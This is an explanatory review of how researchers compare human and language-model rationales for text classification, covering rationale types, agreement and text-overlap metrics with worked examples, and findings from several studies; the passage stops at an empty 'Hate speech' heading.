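# Model and Human Rationales for Classification Decisions: Agreement, Verbosity and Persuasiveness

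## What is a rationale, and what can it be compared with?

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as marking a film review as positive or negative, or deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules. A rationale is the reason that a person or a model gives for the label. Annotators have marked rationales in datasets since the 2000s, and large language models now produce them on request, by picking out words in the text or writing a few sentences about it. Researchers compare human and model rationales to learn whether models' reasons resemble people's and whether anyone should rely on them.

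The example below comes from natural language inference, the task of classifying pairs of sentences. The label indicates whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints the pair with the words that a person and several models picked out. The written explanation in the last row is invented.

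| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | Five children playing soccer chase after a ball. |
| Hypothesis | There are ten children playing. |
| Label | Contradiction |
| Person's highlight | Five; ten |
| Highlight from the model Mistral-7B | Five children; ten children |
| Model's written explanation (invented) | The first sentence describes five children, but the second says there are ten. Both counts cannot be right, so the sentences contradict each other. |

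Two other models did worse on this pair. GPT-4 Turbo picked "children" and "ten", and Llama-3-8B picked "children" and "playing", which leaves out both numbers.

### Kinds of rationale

The two highlights in the table are extractive rationales, which contain only words from the text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, lists the properties researchers have wanted from highlights. A highlight should be short, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone support the label. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the evidence for the label.

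A free-text rationale consists of new sentences, so it can include knowledge that the text leaves out. In one of the review's examples, a race dog is running on a track in the premise and around its yard in the hypothesis. The written explanation is that people don't usually have a race track in their yard, which no highlight could express. Highlighting also can't explain some labels that depend on something being absent. For example, a comment is labeled "no attack" because it contains no offensive words, so there is nothing to highlight.

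Models' rationales come from prompting or from calculation. A self-explanation is a model's response to a prompt to explain its own label, and it may be extractive or free-text. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, first asked models to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. If the answer was right, they then asked for a limited number of words from the review as evidence. When Fayyaz and colleagues compared models with people, they had the models explain the correct label, whatever the models would have answered, because human highlights explain the correct label.

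An attribution method calculates a score for each input word from the model's internals, without prompting the model for reasons. The score estimates how much the word contributed to the label. Attention-based methods use the weights with which the model combines information from different words. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. A common variant, Input×Gradient, also takes the size of those numbers into account. Since every word gets a score, the researcher has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words count as the rationale. Brandl and Eberle found that attribution methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker at the start of the input, which a reader wouldn't consider evidence.

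### Where human rationales come from

Collecting rationales started as a way to save labelling work. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight passages in film reviews that would give someone a reason to see or avoid the film. For each highlight, they made a copy of the review without that passage and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. For most annotators, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review.

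In one task, their annotators were given the review's class and marked support for it. In another, they chose the class themselves and then marked their reasons. The number of passages marked per review ranged from about 5 for one annotator to about 11 for another, and the guidelines told them not to look for every supporting passage. The same text could also be used to support opposite classes. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a sign of a positive review, while another marked part of that passage as support for a negative one.

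Both ways of collecting rationales are still in use, and each has a drawback. An annotator who is given a label may not believe it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that the explanation may then be no better than a guess. Letting annotators choose the label avoids this but produces reasons for different labels. In one of the datasets that Brandl and Eberle used, about eight people per sentence first picked a label and then marked their reasons. The researchers kept only the highlights from people who had picked the correct label, so the comparison left out the reasons for other labels.

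Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) were the first to collect written explanations on a large scale, in *e-SNLI*, the dataset that contains the pair about the children. They took an existing set of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs and paid crowdworkers to explain the labels. Given a pair and its label, a worker highlighted the words that seemed essential, then wrote an explanation using those words. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, while for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

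"Five" and "ten" are therefore the least a worker could mark for a contradiction. A model that also marks "children" twice breaks no rule, but it overlaps less with the human highlight. The written explanations also tend to be short. Camburu and colleagues note that workers had an incentive to write less and often gave only one of several reasons. They graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment.

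*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned collections like these into a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. It puts seven datasets into one format. They include the film reviews, e-SNLI, a set of factual claims with evidence, and a set of articles on clinical trials. Their average text length ranges from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial articles. ERASER scores a model's highlight on its overlap with the human one and on how the model's prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed. Zaidan's annotators stopped highlighting once they had enough evidence, so a model that found further good evidence in the same review would have lost marks. For parts of the test data, DeYoung and colleagues collected new highlights that covered all the evidence.

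By then human rationales had become the standard for judging models' rationales, though Zaidan and colleagues had created them for a different purpose. Some reference rationales are now produced with the help of models. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o drafts rationales of at most 30 words for a dataset of hateful memes, and people correct them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) goes further. It compares several models on human highlights of hate speech, selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most reliable, and uses it to mark the reference words in two other datasets. A high score against such references shows agreement with another model, and only indirectly with people.

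### Four different questions

Readers can judge a model's rationale by its agreement with a person's rationale, its plausibility (whether it seems reasonable), its persuasiveness (whether it convinces them) and its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached the label).

Much of the literature calls all of the first three "plausibility". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that other authors call this persuasiveness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) observes that researchers often measure it by similarity to human highlights or by asking people directly. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives the broad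 definition and says that agreement can serve as the measure in practice. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines plausibility as alignment with human rationales. A paper that reports high plausibility may therefore have measured only word overlap with human rationales, without asking any readers how convincing the explanations were.

The pair about the children shows why word overlap needs a separate name from the quality of a reason. The person also picked half of the words that Mistral-7B picked, and half of those that GPT-4 Turbo picked. Yet "five children, ten children" is a good reason, while "children, ten" leaves out one of the two numbers that clash. The written explanation is even harder to score this way, because it makes the person's point mostly in other words. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists the failure to match different wording with the same meaning among the weaknesses of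 word overlap.

Asking people also raises the question of whom to ask. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a lay reader may be impressed by the technical vocabulary in a medical explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot. They also object to treating one person's explanation as the standard when several would be valid.

A reasonable explanation can still fail to persuade. A careful reader might agree that the numbers are relevant but still reject the label and call the pair neutral, because five children are chasing the ball and another five may be playing somewhere else. To measure persuasion, a study has to compare what people think with and without the rationale. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) does this for question answering. People rate how likely an answer is on a five-point scale, given no rationale, an argument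 for the answer, an argument against it, or both arguments.

Faithfulness differs from the other properties because readers' opinions can't settle it. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, picks the right label 67% of the time. It can do this because certain words tend to go with certain labels. A language model might rely on the same shortcut and then, when prompted, mark "five" and "ten" and write the explanation in the table. The rationale would match the person's, seem reasonable and perhaps persuade, but it would be wrong about where the label came from. One reason to suspect this is that Fayyaz and colleagues found that the open models they tested, including Mistral-7B, labelled e-SNLI pairs at close to chance before further training. Evidently, a model can pick sensible words for a label it is given even when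 it is poor at predicting the label itself.

Conversely, a high score for the marker at the start of the input may well reflect something real about the model's computation, but it gives a reader no reason to accept or reject the classification.

Human rationales have this problem too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly manipulated. A person's highlight is good evidence of what people accept as a reason for the label, but weaker evidence of how that person reached it. Partly for this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against calling models' highlights "rationales". The term is still used, but they argue that it suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of words.

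### Where people act on rationales

Which question matters depends on the reader's task, and several kinds of work require the reader to decide whether to keep a label.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. Some posts came with no explanation, some with the text of the relevant rule, and some with tagged passages that showed, for example, who the target was and which words dehumanised them. The rule text made no difference to speed. The tagged passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. These explanations came from a human-annotated dataset because the best model available got them right only about half the time, so the study doesn't show how a model's highlights would affect moderators.

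In fact-checking research, readers' judgements of a rationale can overturn a dataset's label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a check on datasets that label whether a document supports a statement. Two annotators read a model's reasoning about the statement. If both find it correct and see nothing debatable in it, the researchers conclude that the dataset's label was wrong. A persuasive but wrong rationale could therefore lead them to reject a correct label. The judgements were not easy, and the researchers revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases in a further round of checking.

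Dataset labelling has the same weak point on a larger scale. *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025) describes a system by Wang and colleagues in which a model supplies labels with explanations and a separate verifier flags doubtful labels for people to redo. Other tools fill in the model's label and let an expert accept or edit it. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such help shifts people's labels towards the model's suggestions on subjective tasks. Subjective labels often leave plenty of room for this shift. In *CALICO*'s own data, two trained coders using the same written guide agreed only 34.8% of the time on how intimate users' messages to companion chatbots were.

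## How is agreement between two rationales measured?

For highlights, measuring agreement comes down to counting the words that a person and a model both marked. Researchers turn the count into a score in several ways. Take this invented film review of 20 words, which a person and a model both label positive:

> The plot is thin and jokes rarely land, but the two leads are so charming that I never really minded.

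The person highlights four words, "leads are so charming". The model highlights six, "are so charming" and "never really minded". They share three words.

### Scores for highlighted words

Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, here 3 out of 6. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model also marked, here 3 out of 4. Either one is easy to raise on its own. A model that marks the whole text gets perfect recall, and a model that marks one obvious word often gets perfect precision. Researchers therefore combine them in F1, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

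Intersection-over-union divides the number of words that both sides marked by the number that at least one side marked. The person and the model marked seven distinct words in total, and both marked three of them, so the score is 3/7.

Cohen's kappa also counts the words that both sides left unmarked, and it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The person and the model made the same choice on 16 of the 20 words (both marked 3 and both skipped 13), so observed agreement is 0.80. The person marked 20% of the words and the model 30%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would both mark a given word 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3) and both skip it 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.62. Kappa is the gain over chance (0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18) divided by the largest possible gain (1 − 0.62 = 0.38), which is about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means identical highlights, and 0 means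 agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose the model marks all 12 words from "but" to the end of the review, including the four the person marked. In the table, H is the number of words the person marked, M is the number the model marked, and S is the number both marked.

| Measure | Formula | Model marks 6 words, 3 shared | Model marks 12 words, 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | S / M | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
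| Recall | S / H | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 2S / (H + M) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Intersection-over-union | S / (H + M − S) | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.18/0.38 = 0.47 | 0.16/0.56 = 0.29 |

The longer highlight contains all the person's evidence, but every score except recall is lower because overlap measures penalise over-marking. Extra words raise F1 only if the share of them that match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, more than 30% of the extra words have to match. Going from 6 words to 12 added only one match, "leads", so just 17% of the extra words matched.

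The score doesn't distinguish padding from evidence that the person left out. "But" and "that" are padding, while "never really minded" is about as good a reason for the positive label as the charming leads. The person may have stopped early, as Zaidan's annotators did.

For a single text, F1 and intersection-over-union can each be calculated from the other (intersection-over-union equals F1 / (2 − F1)), so they are not separate pieces of evidence. An F1 of 0.60 in one paper and an intersection-over-union of 0.43 in another may represent the same level of agreement.

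DeYoung and colleagues use a variant with a confusingly similar name, "IOU F1", which compares whole passages. A model's passage counts as a match if its intersection-over-union with one of the person's passages is above 0.5, and F1 is then calculated from the matches. In the example, "are so charming" matches the person's passage (3/4 = 0.75) and "never really minded" matches nothing, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67. The 12-word highlight is one long passage with an overlap of only 0.33, so it doesn't count as a match and the score is 0.

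Attribution methods score words but don't produce a fixed highlight. One way to compare them with a person's highlight is to mark the top-scoring word, then the top two, and so on, calculating precision and recall each time. DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the resulting curve, which is large when the words the person highlighted rank near the top.

### What would random words score?

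An F1 of 0.50 may be good or no better than chance, depending on how many words the person marked. If the person marked H words in a text of N words, and M words are picked at random, the expected number of matches is H × M / N. When M equals H, the expected F1 is H / N, the share of the text that the person marked. In the film review, that is 4/20, or 0.20. If the person had marked 10 of the 20 words, random picking would give an expected F1 of 0.50.

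Random words also score higher when there are more of them. Marking six random words in the review gives an expected F1 of 0.24, marking 12 gives 0.30, and marking the entire review gives 0.33. A fair random baseline therefore needs as many words as the model's highlight.

Fayyaz and colleagues calculated a random baseline for three datasets by picking as many random words as the person had marked and averaging F1 over 100 repetitions. The baseline was 0.27 on e-SNLI, 0.34 on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and 0.22 on a set of medical workers' biographies. On FEVER, every model that chose its own number of words scored below the baseline. This is a poor result, but the comparison isn't quite even, because only the baseline used the person's word count.

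Kappa handles this problem better because marking words at random gives an expected kappa of 0, however many are marked, and marking the whole review gives exactly 0. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 because F1 depends on the share of words marked and does not correct for chance agreement. They calculate kappa for each text, average the results, and describe values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement.

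Kappa, however, depends on the length of the text. If the marks from the first example stay the same (four words, six words, three shared) and only the review's length changes, kappa is 0.23 for 10 words, 0.47 for 20 and 0.58 for 100, while F1 stays at 0.60. The two measures are nearly equal on long texts with short highlights but can differ widely on short texts, so kappas from datasets with very different text lengths are hard to compare.

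### Who decides how long the highlight is?

Because the length of a rationale affects all these scores, researchers have to decide who sets it. Fayyaz and colleagues tested one prompt that let the model pick any number of words, and another that gave the number of words the person had marked in that text and asked for exactly that many.

When the model must mark the same number of words as the human, precision, recall and F1 are equal, and the score depends only on which words the model picks. This makes it a cleaner test of whether the model recognises the same evidence, but it removes any difference in verbosity. It also gives the model the length of the human highlight, which it wouldn't have in normal use. Letting the model decide how many words to mark is more realistic, but a low score could then mean that it marked the wrong words, too many or too few.

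Running both versions helps separate these explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues found that agreement rose when models were given the number of words the person had marked, so some of the shortfall came from how many words the models marked. The control is imperfect, since models sometimes returned the wrong number of words or words that weren't in the text.

### Merging several people's highlights

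The examples so far have only one human highlight per text, but many datasets have several, which researchers usually merge into a single reference by majority. Brandl and Eberle scored each word 1 for each annotator who marked it and 0 for each who didn't, then averaged the scores and used 0.5 as the cut-off. For climate claims, where a passage may support or refute the claim, they counted refuting words as −1 and added a second cut-off at −0.5.

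Merging people's highlights by majority vote can remove good reasons. Suppose three people highlight the film review. One marks "leads are so charming", another marks "never really minded", and the third marks only "so charming". The majority highlight is "so charming", because no other words have two votes. The model's six-word highlight gets an F1 of 0.50 against this majority highlight. The same six-word highlight would get 0.60, 0.67 and 0.50 against the three people separately, and 0.92 against every word that anyone marked.

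A majority highlight tends to be short when people give different reasons, and it would be empty if all three people had marked different words. A model that marks several valid reasons then looks verbose.

Disagreement between people also affects what counts as a good score for a model. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority. On e-SNLI, which had three annotators, the average F1 was 0.80 and the average kappa 0.74. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, both were 0.62. These figures probably overstate agreement, because each person's own marks helped form the majority. The problem is clearest in the film reviews, where recall was 0.99 but precision was only 0.69. Each review had two annotators, so a majority presumably required both, and each person's highlights would then automatically contain the majority's words.

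Comparing people with each other avoids this. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) treats one annotator's answers as the truth and another's as the system's output, then averages the scores over all pairs. The average is a reasonable target for a model. If two people agree with an F1 of 0.70, a model that agrees with each of them at 0.70 is doing as well as another person would, and it shouldn't be expected to reach 1. On the climate claims, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36.

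A model could exceed the target. A majority highlight leaves out individual quirks, so a model could agree with it more closely than people agree with one another.

### Scores for written explanations

The oldest automatic scores for written explanations come from machine translation and summarisation, and they count shared words and phrases.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more human references. BLEU starts with the share of the translation's words that also appear in a reference. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so repetition doesn't help. The same calculation for sequences of two, three and four words gives four precision scores, p1 to p4, and BLEU combines them:

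BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is below 1 when the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Long translations don't need a separate penalty because extra words already lower the precision scores.

Lin's *ROUGE* defines the metric's basic version, ROUGE-N, as recall, the share of the reference's words or phrases that also appear in the new text. Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps.

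Extra length lowers BLEU but can never lower a recall-only ROUGE score. Suppose a model's explanation repeats all ten words of a person's explanation and adds ten others. Its single-word precision is 0.50, but its ROUGE recall is 1. Lin tested ROUGE on summaries with target lengths, from about 10 to 400 words, which limited how much a system could gain by writing more. Explanations usually have no such target. ROUGE-L can also combine precision with recall, as F1 does, and then extra length lowers the score.

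Neither approach handles paraphrase well. When Camburu and colleagues collected explanations, they showed workers two ways of saying that a sentence about someone knitting doesn't show that the person is a woman: "Anyone can knit, not just women" and "It cannot be inferred they are women". The researchers preferred the first because it makes sense by itself, but both support the same label for the same reason. The two explanations share only the word "women" and no two-word sequence, so the BLEU score is 0.

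The opposite problem is a wrong explanation with nearly the right words. Camburu and colleagues mention a 20-word explanation that was one word away from being correct. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the sentence "the gunman kill police" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.50 even though it reports the opposite event.

Embedding scores, of which BERTScore is the best known, are meant to compare meanings. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) describes BERTScore as calculating the cosine similarity between words in the two texts, which measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. BERTScore pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages these similarities.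 "Kids" and "children" can therefore count as a near match.

### Do the automatic scores track human judgement?

Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and English speakers' ratings of translations from Chinese. However, they calculated it from the average scores of five translators (three machines and two people), so it provides little evidence about whether BLEU is useful for distinguishing a good sentence from a bad one.

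The results are much weaker for individual explanations. *e-ViL* (2021) compares automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote about images. BERTScore and METEOR, another overlap score, correlated best with the ratings, but the highest correlation was only 0.293. On the dataset with the most speculative explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings, perhaps because there were more ways to explain the same thing.

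*Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites evidence that embedding scores follow human ratings of explanations more closely than BLEU does. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), people approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores, and this mismatch was smaller but still present with BERTScore. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model that added details with no basis in the image or the hypothesis, a problem that was not apparent from its BERTScore or METEOR results.

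Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for scoring explanations, so they graded them by hand. Each test pair in their dataset had three human explanations, and scoring one against the other two gave a BLEU of 22.51 out of 100. Their first model scored almost the same, 22.40, but when they read its explanations for pairs it had labelled correctly, only about 35% were right.

Two other models in the paper scored 24.14 and 27.58, and about 50% and 64% of their explanations were correct, so BLEU ranked these three models correctly. But both scored higher than people did against each other, even though at least a third of each model's explanations were wrong. A BLEU score above the human level therefore doesn't mean that a model's explanations are as good as people's.

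BLEU scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on how the software splits text into words and on the number of references. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still reports BERTScore and a standardised version of BLEU for e-SNLI, and cites earlier work that treats similarity to human explanations as a sign of how plausible users would find an explanation. This similarity is a weak sign of plausibility, since the correlations are below 0.3.

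### Same label, different reasons

Researchers can sort explanations by the kind of reason they give and count how often two explanations fall into the same category, rather than comparing their words. *LiTEx* (2025) does this for natural language inference with eight categories. Six cover reasons based on the text itself, such as the hypothesis mentioning something the premise doesn't, or the two sentences conflicting logically. The other two cover reasons based on world knowledge. A trained annotator sorted three human explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, splitting any explanation that contained several inferences.

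The people who wrote these explanations all had the same label to explain, yet for 61.2% of the pairs, they gave reasons from more than one category. This happened for 78% of entailment pairs, 57% of contradiction pairs and 48% of neutral pairs. Comparing highlights can miss such differences. In one example, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", which would give a perfect F1, but one explained that people don't usually wear them together and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

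The 61% probably overstates how often people reasoned differently, because some categories are very similar. In one pair, the premise is that a person is standing outside with a pile of coconuts, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the pile. One explanation reads "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts". Another says that if the person is with the coconuts, they are near them. The annotator put the first under word meaning and the second under world knowledge, though they make practically the same point. A second annotator sorted 201 other explanations with a kappa of 0.86, so people can apply the categories consistently, but this doesn't show that two categories always represent different reasons.

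*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the categories to two datasets in which annotators chose their own labels. When four annotators all chose the same label, 76% of the pairs of explanations in one dataset fell into the same category, and 62% in the other. The overlap in single words was only about 35% and 40%, even counting words like "the", and the overlap in two-word sequences was 10% to 12%. The category figures are not corrected for chance, and some labels nearly determine the category (most explanations of missing information go with "neutral"), so part of the agreement follows from the shared label.

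Word scores can miss agreement between rationales that give the same reason in different words. In one pair, the premise is that an author has hunches about what goes wrong in managing agencies, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators called the pair neutral. One wrote "It is not clear how realistic the hypotheses were", and the other "The judgment of the hunches is not given in the context". Both give the same reason, but they share only the words "is", "not" and "the". A third annotator wrote "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic" and chose contradiction, so similar reasons can also lead to different labels.

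People also seem to have habits in how they explain their decisions. In one dataset, Hong and colleagues found that one annotator relied on general knowledge about the world in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. How well a model's explanation agrees with a human's may therefore depend on which person wrote it.

Having several human explanations for each item helps in measuring agreement. *LiTEx* compares each model explanation with all the human ones for the same pair and keeps the best match. By this measure, models' explanations were closer to the human ones when the models were given the eight categories. GPT-4o's BLEU score rose from 0.051 to 0.074 (on a scale of 0 to 1). When GPT-4o predicted highlights before writing its explanations, their average length grew from 25 to 28 words, and BLEU didn't improve.

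*LiTEx* suggests that the extra words may be redundant, but length alone can't explain how well a model's explanations match people's. When Llama 3.3 worked from highlights, its explanations became shorter but matched people's less well. GPT-4o's best-matching explanations were slightly longer than its original ones.

### Can a model's explanation stand in for a person's?

Another way to compare explanations is to use them for the same task and see whether the result changes. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) used 341 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and asked a language model to estimate how the 100 labels were split. They gave the model four expert labels, with either the experts' own explanations or model-written ones for the same labels. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is 0 when the estimated split is exactly right.

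GPT-4o's error was 0.265 without labels or explanations, 0.187 with the experts' labels and explanations, and 0.192 with the same labels and model-written explanations, so the model's explanations did almost as well as the experts'. With Llama 3, model-written explanations did very slightly better than human ones (0.234 against 0.238).

Both the content of the explanations and the human labels mattered too. Llama 3's estimates became clearly worse when Chen and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from unrelated pairs that had the same labels. When the models were given one model-written explanation for each possible label, but no human labels showing which ones people had chosen, GPT-4o's error was 0.252, only slightly lower than with neither, and Llama 3's rose from 0.259 to 0.295.

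By this test, explanations can be interchangeable even when their wording differs. However, the test measures how useful they are to a model that is estimating disagreement, not how good people think they are. When an annotator judged 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for accuracy and relevance, the rejected ones worked at least as well as the accepted ones on most measures.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. The human explanations were the most varied, with an average word overlap of 0.34 between two explanations for the same sentence pair, compared with 0.38 to 0.42 when model explanations replaced some of them.

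## Do models highlight the same words as people?

Models' highlights overlap with people's far more than random words would on some tasks, but no more than random words would on others. They match people's highlights well when the evidence is a few obvious words, such as "surgical" in a surgeon's biography, and poorly when the model has to check a claim against a passage of evidence, where people also agree less with each other.

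### Four models on three tasks

Brandl and Eberle compared four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with people on three tasks. The first was the film-review task, in English and in Danish and Italian translations. The second was finding signs of forced labour in news articles, using a fixed list of risk indicators. The third was deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a climate claim.

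The comparison covers only texts that the model classified correctly. This leaves out the texts that were hardest for that model, which probably makes the models look a little better than they are. Each model is also compared on a slightly different set of texts.

Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the film reviews. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on forced labour, depending on the model, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the climate claims.

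For comparison, two people's highlights had an intersection-over-union of 0.73 on forced labour and an average kappa of 0.36 on the climate claims. These measures are on different scales, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. An intersection-over-union of 0.73 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, which would mean a kappa of around 0.8 if the highlights covered no more than a fifth of each article.

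By this rough conversion, even the best model scored far below people on forced labour (0.48 against about 0.8). On the climate claims, the best model scored 0.24, while another person would score 0.36. The best model's score was therefore lower on the climate claims than on forced labour, but closer to what a person would score.

People also tended to mark more of the narrative, while models marked more factual detail. For example, a news article might say, "In 2019, 40 workers at a factory near the port said the owner had taken their passports and would not let them leave." A person might mark "taken their passports and would not let them leave", while a model might mark "40 workers", "factory" and "passports". Both selections come from the right sentence, but they share only one word, so the F1 is 0.15. The model's selection also leaves out that the owner took the passports, which is the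 sign of forced labour.

### How far above chance?

Fayyaz and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 300 claims with evidence from FEVER, and 100 biographies of medical workers, where the label is the person's profession. Their models always explained the correct label, so every text stayed in the analysis.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the F1 when the model chose how many words to mark. The second is the F1 when the prompt specified the number of words the person had marked.

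| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 → 0.43 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.47 → 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.39 → 0.46 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.44 |
| Random words | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

All 15 scores rose when the models were given the number of words to mark. GPT-4 Turbo's gain was tiny on e-SNLI but large on FEVER, so much of its disagreement with people on FEVER came from marking the wrong number of words.

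The second number is the fair one to compare with the random baseline. On FEVER, the three open models scored below the baseline even with the word count, and GPT-3.5 Turbo only matched it.

A model can do worse than chance when people highlight more than keywords. The random F1 of 0.34 on FEVER implies that people marked about a third of the text, so they were marking whole stretches of it. For the claim that the Lincoln-Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, the human highlight is "Alton, on, October, 15". Mistral-7B picked "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates", which are all relevant to the claim but don't match any of the highlighted words. A model that picks key terms will tend to skip words like "on", which a random choice is as likely to include as any other word.

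The human highlight in this example includes the date, which has nothing to do with whether the debates took place in Alton. A model that left the date out would score lower, even though its highlight would be more precise.

Converting these F1 scores to kappa puts them on the same scale as Brandl and Eberle's results. When both sides mark the same number of words in a text, kappa equals (F1 − random) / (1 − random). For GPT-4 Turbo this gives about 0.35 on e-SNLI, 0.14 on FEVER and 0.50 on the biographies. These figures are approximate because the formula holds for single texts and the scores are averages. The 0.14 on FEVER falls within the range that Brandl and Eberle found for climate claims, which is also a fact-checking task. The two studies used different models and annotators, and both found weak agreement on fact-checking.

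Agreement was highest on the biographies. In one, the human annotation highlighted "surgical training" and "MRCS" (a British qualification for surgeons), and Llama-3-8B picked exactly those three words. When told how many words to pick, this small model did almost as well on the biographies as GPT-4 Turbo.

### Asking the model or calculating from its internals

Fayyaz and colleagues also ran three attribution methods on the three open models. They concluded that the words these methods select usually match people's highlights better than prompted highlights do. Before any further training, the best attribution method beat the prompted highlight in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

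This lead is modest and comes from comparing the best of three methods with one prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's prompted highlights scored higher than any attribution result for the smaller models on all three datasets. Attribution methods require access to a model's internals, so nobody outside OpenAI can run them on GPT-4 Turbo.

Brandl and Eberle found the opposite, with prompted highlights closer to people's than those from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the model's output back through its layers to the input words. This may be partly because attribution methods gave high scores to formatting. *Mind the Gap*, which tests models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, also reports that prompted self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement.

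Fayyaz and colleagues trained the open models further on the classification tasks and found that higher accuracy did not reliably bring the models' highlights closer to people's. Accuracy rose sharply on e-SNLI and FEVER, where the models had started close to chance. On e-SNLI, however, agreement between human highlights and those the models gave when prompted fell for all three models, and Llama-3-8B dropped from 0.43 to 0.30, barely above random. On FEVER, agreement rose by 0.04 for Llama-3-8B and hardly changed for the other two.

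By contrast, agreement for the attribution method Input×Gradient rose in eight of the nine combinations. After training, the best attribution method beat the prompted highlight in seven of the nine.

Fayyaz and colleagues explain this by how the two kinds of highlight are produced. An attribution method works on the classification prompt itself, so its highlights change as the model's classification changes. A self-explanation responds to a different prompt, which the model was not trained on. Prompted agreement had no consistent relation to accuracy. Over ten rounds of training, the correlation between them for Llama-3-8B was −0.90 on e-SNLI and 0.86 on FEVER.

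### Hate speech

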